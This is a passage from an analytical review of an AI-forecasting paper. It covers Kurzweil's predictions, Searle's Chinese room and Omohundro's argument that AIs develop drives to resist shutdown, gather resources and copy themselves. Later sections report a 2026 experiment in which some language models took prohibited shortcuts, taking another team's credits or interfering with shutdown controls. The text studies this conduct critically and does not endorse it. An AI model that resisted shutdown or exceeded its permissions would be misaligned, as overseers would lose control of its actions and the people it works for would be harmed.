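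The rest depends largely on how generously a grader reads ordinary words. John Rennie, a former editor of *Scientific American*, gives examples in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010). Kurzweil had predicted that three-dimensional chips would be common in 2009, and later insisted that they were. A 2008 market survey projected that they would make up only about a quarter of the memory market by 2015, and 6% of the rest. He also stood by his prediction of displays built into glasses, saying that some existed and that he had never claimed they would be common. He had also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies. In his defence of that prediction, quoted in a comment under *Assessing Kurzweil: the results*, he counts each core of a processor as a computer.

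In 2022 one reviewer checked a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions, drawn from several books, and counted only those that had come true as written. By that standard, four out of 59 were correct, or 7%. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, had cited the same list to support an accuracy rate of 86%. The reviewer assessed different predictions than Armstrong did and applied stricter rules, so the 7% doesn't show that Armstrong's volunteers were too lenient.

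### What the scores are worth

Even an agreed score would mean little without knowing how well other people would have done. Armstrong and colleagues call the score they found impressive because many of the predictions were specific. When a reader of the 2013 results asked what score chance would give, someone replied that the predictions were too varied to work it out. Another commenter suggested a personal comparison instead and thought Kurzweil had probably done better than they would have, but a reader asked how they could know that without having tried.

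One suggested baseline was a 1998 book by Joseph McMoneagle, who claimed to see the future by psychic "remote viewing". According to a comment under Armstrong's account of the scoring method, McMoneagle predicted an AIDS vaccine by 2008 and how much memory an average computer would have that year. Scoring his book by the rules used for Kurzweil's forecasts would at least show how well a confident author can score without a model of technology.

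Some of Kurzweil's successes also look easy. One reader thought it was already obvious in 1999 that China would be a powerful economic player ten years later. Another replied that China could have stagnated as Japan did, and challenged anyone who found its growth predictable to bet on the next decade. Hindsight bias makes difficulty hard to judge, so Armstrong had good reason to tell graders to ignore it, but the resulting score doesn't measure how much Kurzweil knew that others didn't. One grader concluded that the score was useful only for comparison with the one Kurzweil gave himself.

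Many of the predictions also share assumptions, so they tend to be right or wrong together. A forecaster who expects Moore's law to continue can turn that one belief into separate predictions about laptops, supercomputers and algorithms. The 172 statements therefore provide much less evidence than 172 independent ones would.

The graders came largely from LessWrong and may have shared its biases. One defender of Kurzweil argued that they knew too little about new technology and preferred pessimism because it protected them from disappointment. The graders did disagree with each other in 2020, when their grades for a statement typically varied by about one point on the five-point scale. But they could still have shared a bias, and only graders from elsewhere could rule that out.

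### The model or Kurzweil's judgement

Armstrong and colleagues take the fairly good score the volunteers gave Kurzweil's predictions as support for his model, in which computing power keeps growing exponentially. They take the contrast between that score and his own grades as a sign that he makes poor use of feedback. They therefore advise paying more attention to the model than to his judgement.

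The score can't separate the two, because most of the predictions combine them. For example, a growth curve alone can't show whether people will wear computers as jewellery. A commenter on the 2013 results, who had also graded some of the predictions, found that Kurzweil overestimated changes in hardware and biology but did much better on software. The commenter thought this was even truer of the predictions for 2019. Chips were still made of silicon, not the carbon nanotubes Kurzweil expected, while speech recognition and translation apps had recently started to work well. The commenter doubted that anyone could have predicted this improvement in 1999 from trends in such software alone.

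Kurzweil's errors about what chips would consist of and where people would wear them fit the paper's conclusion quite well, even though a model of computing trends should do best on hardware. Moore's law is only about the number of transistors on a chip, so he had to judge those things himself. It is harder to say whether his software successes came from the trend model or his own judgement, because more computing power probably helped to bring them about, but he still had to see what people would do with it. To settle the question, someone would have to score the predictions that follow from growing computing power separately from those that need a further guess, and Armstrong and colleagues give only the overall result.

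Kurzweil's self-grading is also weak evidence about how he learns. His income from books and lectures depends on his reputation as a forecaster, so he has a reason to defend old predictions in public whatever he thinks of them in private.

### The 2029 forecast

Kurzweil's best-known unsettled forecast is that by 2029 researchers will have reverse-engineered the human brain and built an AI that can pass as human. He has bet on this against the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor, with $20,000 at stake. As of December 2026, the forecast has three years left, and it looks less far-fetched than it did in 2010, when IEEE Spectrum reported the objection that nobody had more than the faintest idea how to do it. Whether a machine can already pass depends on the test, because fooling a casual judge for a few minutes is much easier than fooling experts who ask questions for hours.

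Kurzweil's predicted method, reverse-engineering the brain, looks less accurate than his predicted date of 2029. Today's models converse fluently, although their developers never reverse-engineered the brain. If one of them passes a demanding test by 2029, Kurzweil will have predicted the result correctly but not the method. As with his forecast about roads, his score will then depend on whether the grader counts one prediction or two.

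### Predictions from a story

*The Age of Spiritual Machines* also contains a running conversation with Molly, a fictional woman who lives through the coming century. Armstrong and colleagues treat the characters' reactions as predictions about how real people would behave in the same situations. One of the two predictions they extract is that people will perceive feelings in AIs, even in AIs quite unlike themselves. They consider this fairly safe, since people have long seen personalities in trees and storms, and some have become convinced that simple chatbots were sentient.

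They are less sure of the other prediction, that people and AIs will form lasting social relationships and that these will be the main thing holding a mixed society together. An AI's mind might be so alien that social pressures designed for people would not affect it. Armstrong and colleagues consider this important for safety, because societies already control much dangerous human behaviour through such pressures. The prediction will be difficult to test before a mixed society exists, and even then a test would have to show that social ties, rather than laws or technical controls, held it together.

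Fiction also makes it unclear which predictions the author is committed to. In one exchange that Rennie describes, Kurzweil's interviewer from the future tells him that, thanks to new drugs, most cancers are no longer major killers, and that his forecast was too modest. Kurzweil answers that he hadn't been willing to make that prediction.

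## Drawing testable claims from philosophical arguments: Searle and Omohundro

Volunteers could grade Kurzweil's predictions because he wrote them down with dates, but philosophical arguments about AI are rarely so easy to check. Armstrong and colleagues believe that a reader can still get testable claims out of such arguments, and they use one by the philosopher J. R. Lucas as a short example.

The logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic has a true sentence that the system can't prove. This is called its Gödel sentence, and it in effect means "this sentence has no proof". Lucas argued in 1961 that a machine could never recognise the truth of its own Gödel sentence, as people supposedly can with theirs, and that AI is therefore impossible. His argument is hard to test because it sets no limit on what the machine can do. Lucas's intuition seems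 to be that such sentences cause real trouble for anyone building an AI. Armstrong and colleagues extract a weaker prediction from this, that self-reference will be a problem for advanced AIs.

They also look for what Lucas took for granted. His argument suits an ideal system that instantly proves everything it can prove. But people overlook consequences of their own beliefs and contradict themselves without their reasoning collapsing. Lucas assumed that a program on a real computer is more like the ideal system than like a person. Whether he was right about that is a much narrower question than whether AI is possible.

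The extracted prediction is still vague. A program that sometimes mishandles a sentence about itself would confirm a loose reading of it. A strict reading requires self-reference to hinder the development of AI, and there is little sign that it has.

Extracting a testable claim also makes it easy to attribute to an author something they did not say. Armstrong and colleagues point out that the first tricks in Schopenhauer's satirical guide to winning arguments are to stretch the opponent's claim and to narrow one's own. They recommend looking for the most reasonable falsifiable version of a claim and judging its truth later. Sometimes very little of the original argument remains. Bruce Edmonds, for example, showed that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. This does not rule out AI, because a machine could still outperform people in every situation they will ever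 meet.

### The Chinese room

*Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980) responded to claims about programs like one from Roger Schank's group at Yale, which answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out without paying. A person asked whether he ate it will say no, although this is never stated, and Schank's program could give the same kind of answer. Some researchers concluded that such a program literally understood the story.

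Searle imagines himself locked in a room with Chinese writing and a set of rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He follows the rules and passes back answers that nobody could tell from a native speaker's. He is doing everything a computer running a program does, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He concludes that running the right program isn't enough to make a computer understand anything.

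Armstrong and colleagues find four assumptions in Searle's argument. The first two are that the room preserves everything that matters about the AI's program and that intuitions about the room are a sound guide to algorithms. The other two are that specific intuitions are correct: that the room only shuffles symbols without grasping their meaning, and that people do grasp meaning. Anyone who rejects one of these assumptions can reject the conclusion. For example, some of Searle's critics said that the whole room understands Chinese, even if the man inside doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors, so that he was the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Philosophers who don't share Searle's intuitions remained unconvinced, and his expertise can't settle the matter because theirs is comparable.

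Since the imaginary program behaves perfectly, the thought experiment predicts nothing about what AIs will be able to do. Armstrong and colleagues therefore turn to the arguments around it, and extract these predictions:

- Philosophical progress on how symbols get their meaning may help people design better AIs.
- Symbolic AI, the dominant approach in 1980, will fail, because its supporters mistake the manipulation of labelled symbols for understanding.
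- Other things being equal, a project that uses brain-like components is more likely to succeed than one that copies the functions of the mind.

They graded the predictions about philosophy and symbolic AI as correct, and thought it too early to judge the one about brain-like components.

The prediction about symbolic AI has held up best. SHRDLU, a program from around 1970, could respond sensibly to "pick up a big red block", but only in a small world of blocks. Today's language models are neural networks, which learn how to use such words from enormous amounts of text. Symbolic programs such as the Lean proof checker remain useful, but they didn't lead to machines that converse. Searle deserves only limited credit for the prediction, because his argument would apply equally to a symbolic program that could converse, and Dreyfus had described many of the difficulties 15 years earlier.

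The paper grades the prediction about philosophy as "correct", but "undecided" would be fairer. The paper's only evidence is that researchers moved away from symbolic AI, which doesn't show that a better theory of meaning caused the change. Philosophers still disagree about what meaning is, and developers have made great progress without an agreed theory. The wording "may help" is also so cautious that almost nothing could refute the prediction.

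Whether the prediction about brain-like components came true depends on what counts as brain-like. It looks like a success if neural networks count, since they borrow from the brain the idea of joining many simple units by connections of varying strength. But they normally run on ordinary digital chips, and Searle had already considered something much closer to a brain. In 1980 he discussed a program that simulates every nerve signal in a Chinese speaker's brain, and compared it to a man opening and closing valves on a system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. The right answers come out of the pipes, but neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. According to Searle, the simulation copies the pattern of the signals but not the brain's power to produce mental states.

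Searle later applied the same reasoning to neural networks. In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990), he replaced the man in the room with a gym full of men who each do the work of part of a network, and argued that no understanding would appear there either. A serial computer can compute anything that a parallel one can, so he thought the "brainlike" design made no difference. He didn't rule out minds made of silicon, but said they would need the same causal powers as brains. In *The Failures of Computationalism* (1993), he added that a molecule-for-molecule copy of the network in his skull would duplicate a brain, while a network defined only by its computations would not. The paper's rule against later clarifications excludes both articles, but the water pipe example is in the original text and leads to the same conclusion.

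By Searle's standard, the successful projects of the past decade are the kind that was predicted to do worse. This counts only moderately against the extracted prediction, because digital computing has had far more money and engineers than any attempt to build with brain-like materials.

It counts even less against Searle. To reach their prediction, Armstrong and colleagues added the assumption that imitating understanding is harder for a machine that lacks it. But the man in the Chinese room imitates understanding perfectly, so Searle had no reason to accept the prediction. By adding the assumption, Armstrong and colleagues came close to the mistake they had warned about.

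### Omohundro's chess machine

Omohundro's argument is easier to turn into a prediction because it is about behaviour. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 talk, Omohundro (2009) asks what a powerful chess-playing robot would do if nobody had designed it very carefully. He argues that it would do several things nobody had programmed it to do. It would resist being switched off, because then it could no longer play chess. It would try to acquire resources and copy itself onto other machines, because more computing power would improve its play. It would also protect its goal, because a future version with a different goal would stop pursuing chess.

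Armstrong and colleagues divide the thesis in two. The weak claim is that AIs of many designs could develop these drives, and they consider it nearly certain, because each step makes the machine better at its original goal. The strong claim is that AIs very likely would develop them. For this they identify four hidden assumptions:

- Either superintelligent AIs would have different motivations from a significant share of people, or typical people would also develop AI drives if they became superintelligent.
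- For an AI, the benefits of being harder to exploit outweigh the possible costs of becoming an expected utility maximiser, an agent that chooses whatever gives it the highest average score.
- Realistic AIs with such scores, called utility functions, are alike enough for general statements about nearly all of them to hold.
- Their drives would be very strong, so that they would sacrifice anything else to their goals.

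The assumption about motivation comes from using people as possible counterexamples, a substitute for the counterfactual resiliency test. If an AI could have any motivation a person can have, the drives should appear in people too. But many people turn down powerful careers, avoid becoming more rational, or damage their minds for pleasure. A reader of the forum version, *AI prediction case study 5*, objected that trading rationality for pleasure is no counterexample, because rationality was only a means. If it were, spending money on a trip to Tahiti would prove that people don't earn money in order to spend it. The reader is right that such people may still have the drive, but their behaviour shows that other values can easily outweigh it, which makes it much less dangerous.

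### From losing money to maximising utility

The assumption about exploitation involves the expected utility maximiser, an agent that gives each possible outcome a number, its utility. For each action, it multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the highest total.

Omohundro gives the example of an agent that can't be described this way because its preferences are circular. It prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Suppose it starts in Memphis with $100 and will pay $10 for any move it prefers. It pays to go to Chicago, then to New York, then back to Memphis, where it has $70 left. After two more rounds it has $10. *Money-Pump Arguments* describes the general pattern, in which an agent pays for something it could have kept for free. Utilities prevent this because no set of numbers can rank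 the cities in a circle. If Memphis is worth 3, New York 2 and Chicago 1, the agent may pay to leave Chicago, but it won't pay for a round trip.

Omohundro infers that a self-improving AI will notice such flaws and remove them until it behaves like an expected utility maximiser. Armstrong and colleagues give four reasons why this doesn't follow.

Calculating the expected utility of every action takes too much computing power, as Omohundro acknowledges, so a real agent can get only part of the benefit. The change is also risky, because a maximiser will sacrifice anything missing from its utility function for the smallest gain in what the function includes. An AI that doesn't fully understand its own values could leave some out and lose them for good, so it might judge the change too dangerous to make.

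They also argue that an agent that is exploitable in theory may lose little in practice. People buy overpriced extended warranties, but they don't usually pay repeatedly for a series of trades that leaves them where they started. An AI that loses only small amounts would have little reason to redesign itself. Finally, agents that live together may agree to give up some individual rationality for the sake of the group, so the pressure to become more rational is strongest where competitors are looking for weaknesses.

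Omohundro partly answers the point about small losses in his talk. He says that markets and evolution create pressure to fix only the weaknesses that somebody is currently exploiting, whereas an AI examining its own design would consider every possible weakness. But he adds that it would remove them if this didn't take too many resources, so whether it removes a small weakness still depends on whether the benefit justifies the resources. An agent that already maximises expected utility would not accept even a tiny avoidable loss, but the argument is about an agent that doesn't yet maximise it.

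Armstrong and colleagues also wrongly credit a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern with showing that every agent that isn't an expected utility maximiser is exploitable. The theorem shows that an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions behaves as if it maximises expected utility. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, argues that nobody has proved the claim about exploitation, although people in AI safety had been relying on such theorems for about 15 years.

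The gap concerns agents that can't compare some of their options. Suppose an agent can't rank Memphis against Chicago, and still can't when $10 is added to Memphis. No utility function describes these preferences, because if the cities had equal utility, the agent would prefer Memphis with the extra $10. The agent could lose money by swapping Memphis plus $10 for Chicago, then Chicago for Memphis alone. But it can avoid this without becoming a utility maximiser, by never accepting an option worse than one it has already given up. Some readers thought Thornley's title went too far, since the theorems people cite are real and do concern a kind of coherence, but this objection doesn't close the gap. The case against circular preferences still holds, but much of the strong claim depends on the inference to full utility maximisation, which is weaker than assumed in the paper.

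AIs might still come to resemble utility maximisers for other reasons. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes. In the largest models, the probability of finding a circular preference fell below 1%, and a utility function predicted larger models' choices more accurately than smaller models'. This supports part of Omohundro's conclusion but not his explanation, because these models hadn't redesigned themselves to avoid exploitation. The study also measured only the choices models state, which may differ from what they do when they can act.

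Even if a machine's behaviour fit a utility function perfectly, that would reveal little about how dangerous it is. As Armstrong and colleagues note, any sequence of decisions fits some utility function, perhaps a very complicated one. A machine that always shuts down on request also maximises a utility function. The alarming predictions apply mainly to machines with simple goals, such as winning at chess. The paper considered it fairly reasonable to expect simple goals because human morality would be so hard to encode. That argument was more convincing in 2013 than it is now that language models learn a great deal about human concerns from text.

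### What later theory and experiments add

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a theorem about how often keeping options open is the best choice. For example, an agent might choose between a state in which it is permanently off and a room with two states, where it can stay in either one. If the three states are given rewards of 1, 2 and 3, being off has the highest reward in two of the six possible orders, so a far-sighted agent avoids shutdown in the other four. The theorem extends this to much larger problems. If one choice leads to a larger set of options that includes the equivalent of everything the other offers, at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the larger set as favour the smaller one.

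This strengthens the case for the weak claim but doesn't establish the strong one. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that an agent acts on the rewards it has, not on rearrangements of them, and the theorem doesn't show which rewards training will produce. He also imagines adding "Dreamland", a large network of connected states that the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. Dreamland has the most options, so the same counting implies that most agents will go there. Either this gives designers an easy way to make AIs harmless, or counting states is a poor guide to what agents want.

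Thorstad also separates three claims that people often merge: that power would help an agent reach its goals, that the agent will pursue power, and that it will pursue enough power to disempower humanity permanently. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it. He is questioning something close to the paper's fourth hidden assumption, that an AI's drives would override everything else.

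Even an AI that cared only about its own goal might prefer peace. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that an AI that isn't confident of winning has less reason to fight, as well as less chance of success. Suppose it values victory at 100, defeat at 0 and cooperation at 30. It gains from conflict only if its chance of winning is above 30%, so the argument gives little reassurance about an AI that is sure to win.

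Experiments can now test some of this behaviour directly. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, gave ten language models seven office-style computing tasks. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking another team's budget credits without approval or interfering with the controls that would shut down a machine. The experimenters ran each task in eight versions, three times per model, for 1,680 runs. In most versions the rules prohibited the shortcut.

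The models took shortcuts in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none. Models took shortcuts more often when doing so was useful, but describing the task as critical made no difference. They took the prohibited shortcut in 4 of 210 runs in the basic version, and in 37 when the official route was blocked. When the rules allowed the shortcut, the rate was about 8% if it helped with the task and 0.5% if it didn't. In one blocked task, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team, whereas GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished.

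These results support the weak claim, since some models break rules to obtain resources or keep a machine running because it helps with a task, although nobody told them to. The results give the strong claim little support, because even with the official route blocked, models didn't take the shortcut in more than 80% of runs. They don't refute it either, because Omohundro was writing about much more powerful systems designed without great care, and developers train these models to follow instructions. Some of the shortcuts also only resemble AI drives, since keeping a rented machine running isn't the same as a model protecting itself. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence that the models were planning strategically against their users.

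### Do failed rebuttals count as evidence?

Armstrong and colleagues offer one more argument, which also applies to the broader thesis that AIs will be dangerous unless people program them exceptionally well. Critics have often proposed easy ways to remove the danger, sometimes in question sessions after talks, and supporters of the thesis have found a flaw each time. If experts keep producing bad counterarguments, the next one is probably bad too, especially if it looks obvious. Armstrong and colleagues don't treat this as proof, but they say the predictions seem solid enough for AI designers to keep in mind.

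Repeated failure does make a simple refutation less likely, since somebody would probably have found one by now. How much less likely depends on how hard people tried. Omohundro describes audience members standing up, red in the face, and screaming at him, which is poor evidence about what a careful critic could achieve. Failed attempts may also show only that a problem is difficult, as with Fermat's Last Theorem, which was true even though mathematicians found errors in proposed proofs for centuries.

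The record of failure is uncertain. The paper cites two examples and doesn't count the rest, and the people who declared the rebuttals flawed were defending their own thesis. Armstrong and colleagues didn't accept Kurzweil's grading of his own predictions, and they should have been equally wary here.

The failed rebuttals were also mostly proposals for making AI safe easily. Their failure suggests that safety isn't easy, but it doesn't show that AIs will very likely develop dangerous drives. The paper's own four reasons successfully rebut that stronger claim, or at least its inference to utility maximisation, and Thornley and Thorstad have since added others. If a run of bad arguments should make people suspicious of the next one, that also applies to supporters of the stronger claim, who spent years citing theorems that didn't prove what they needed.
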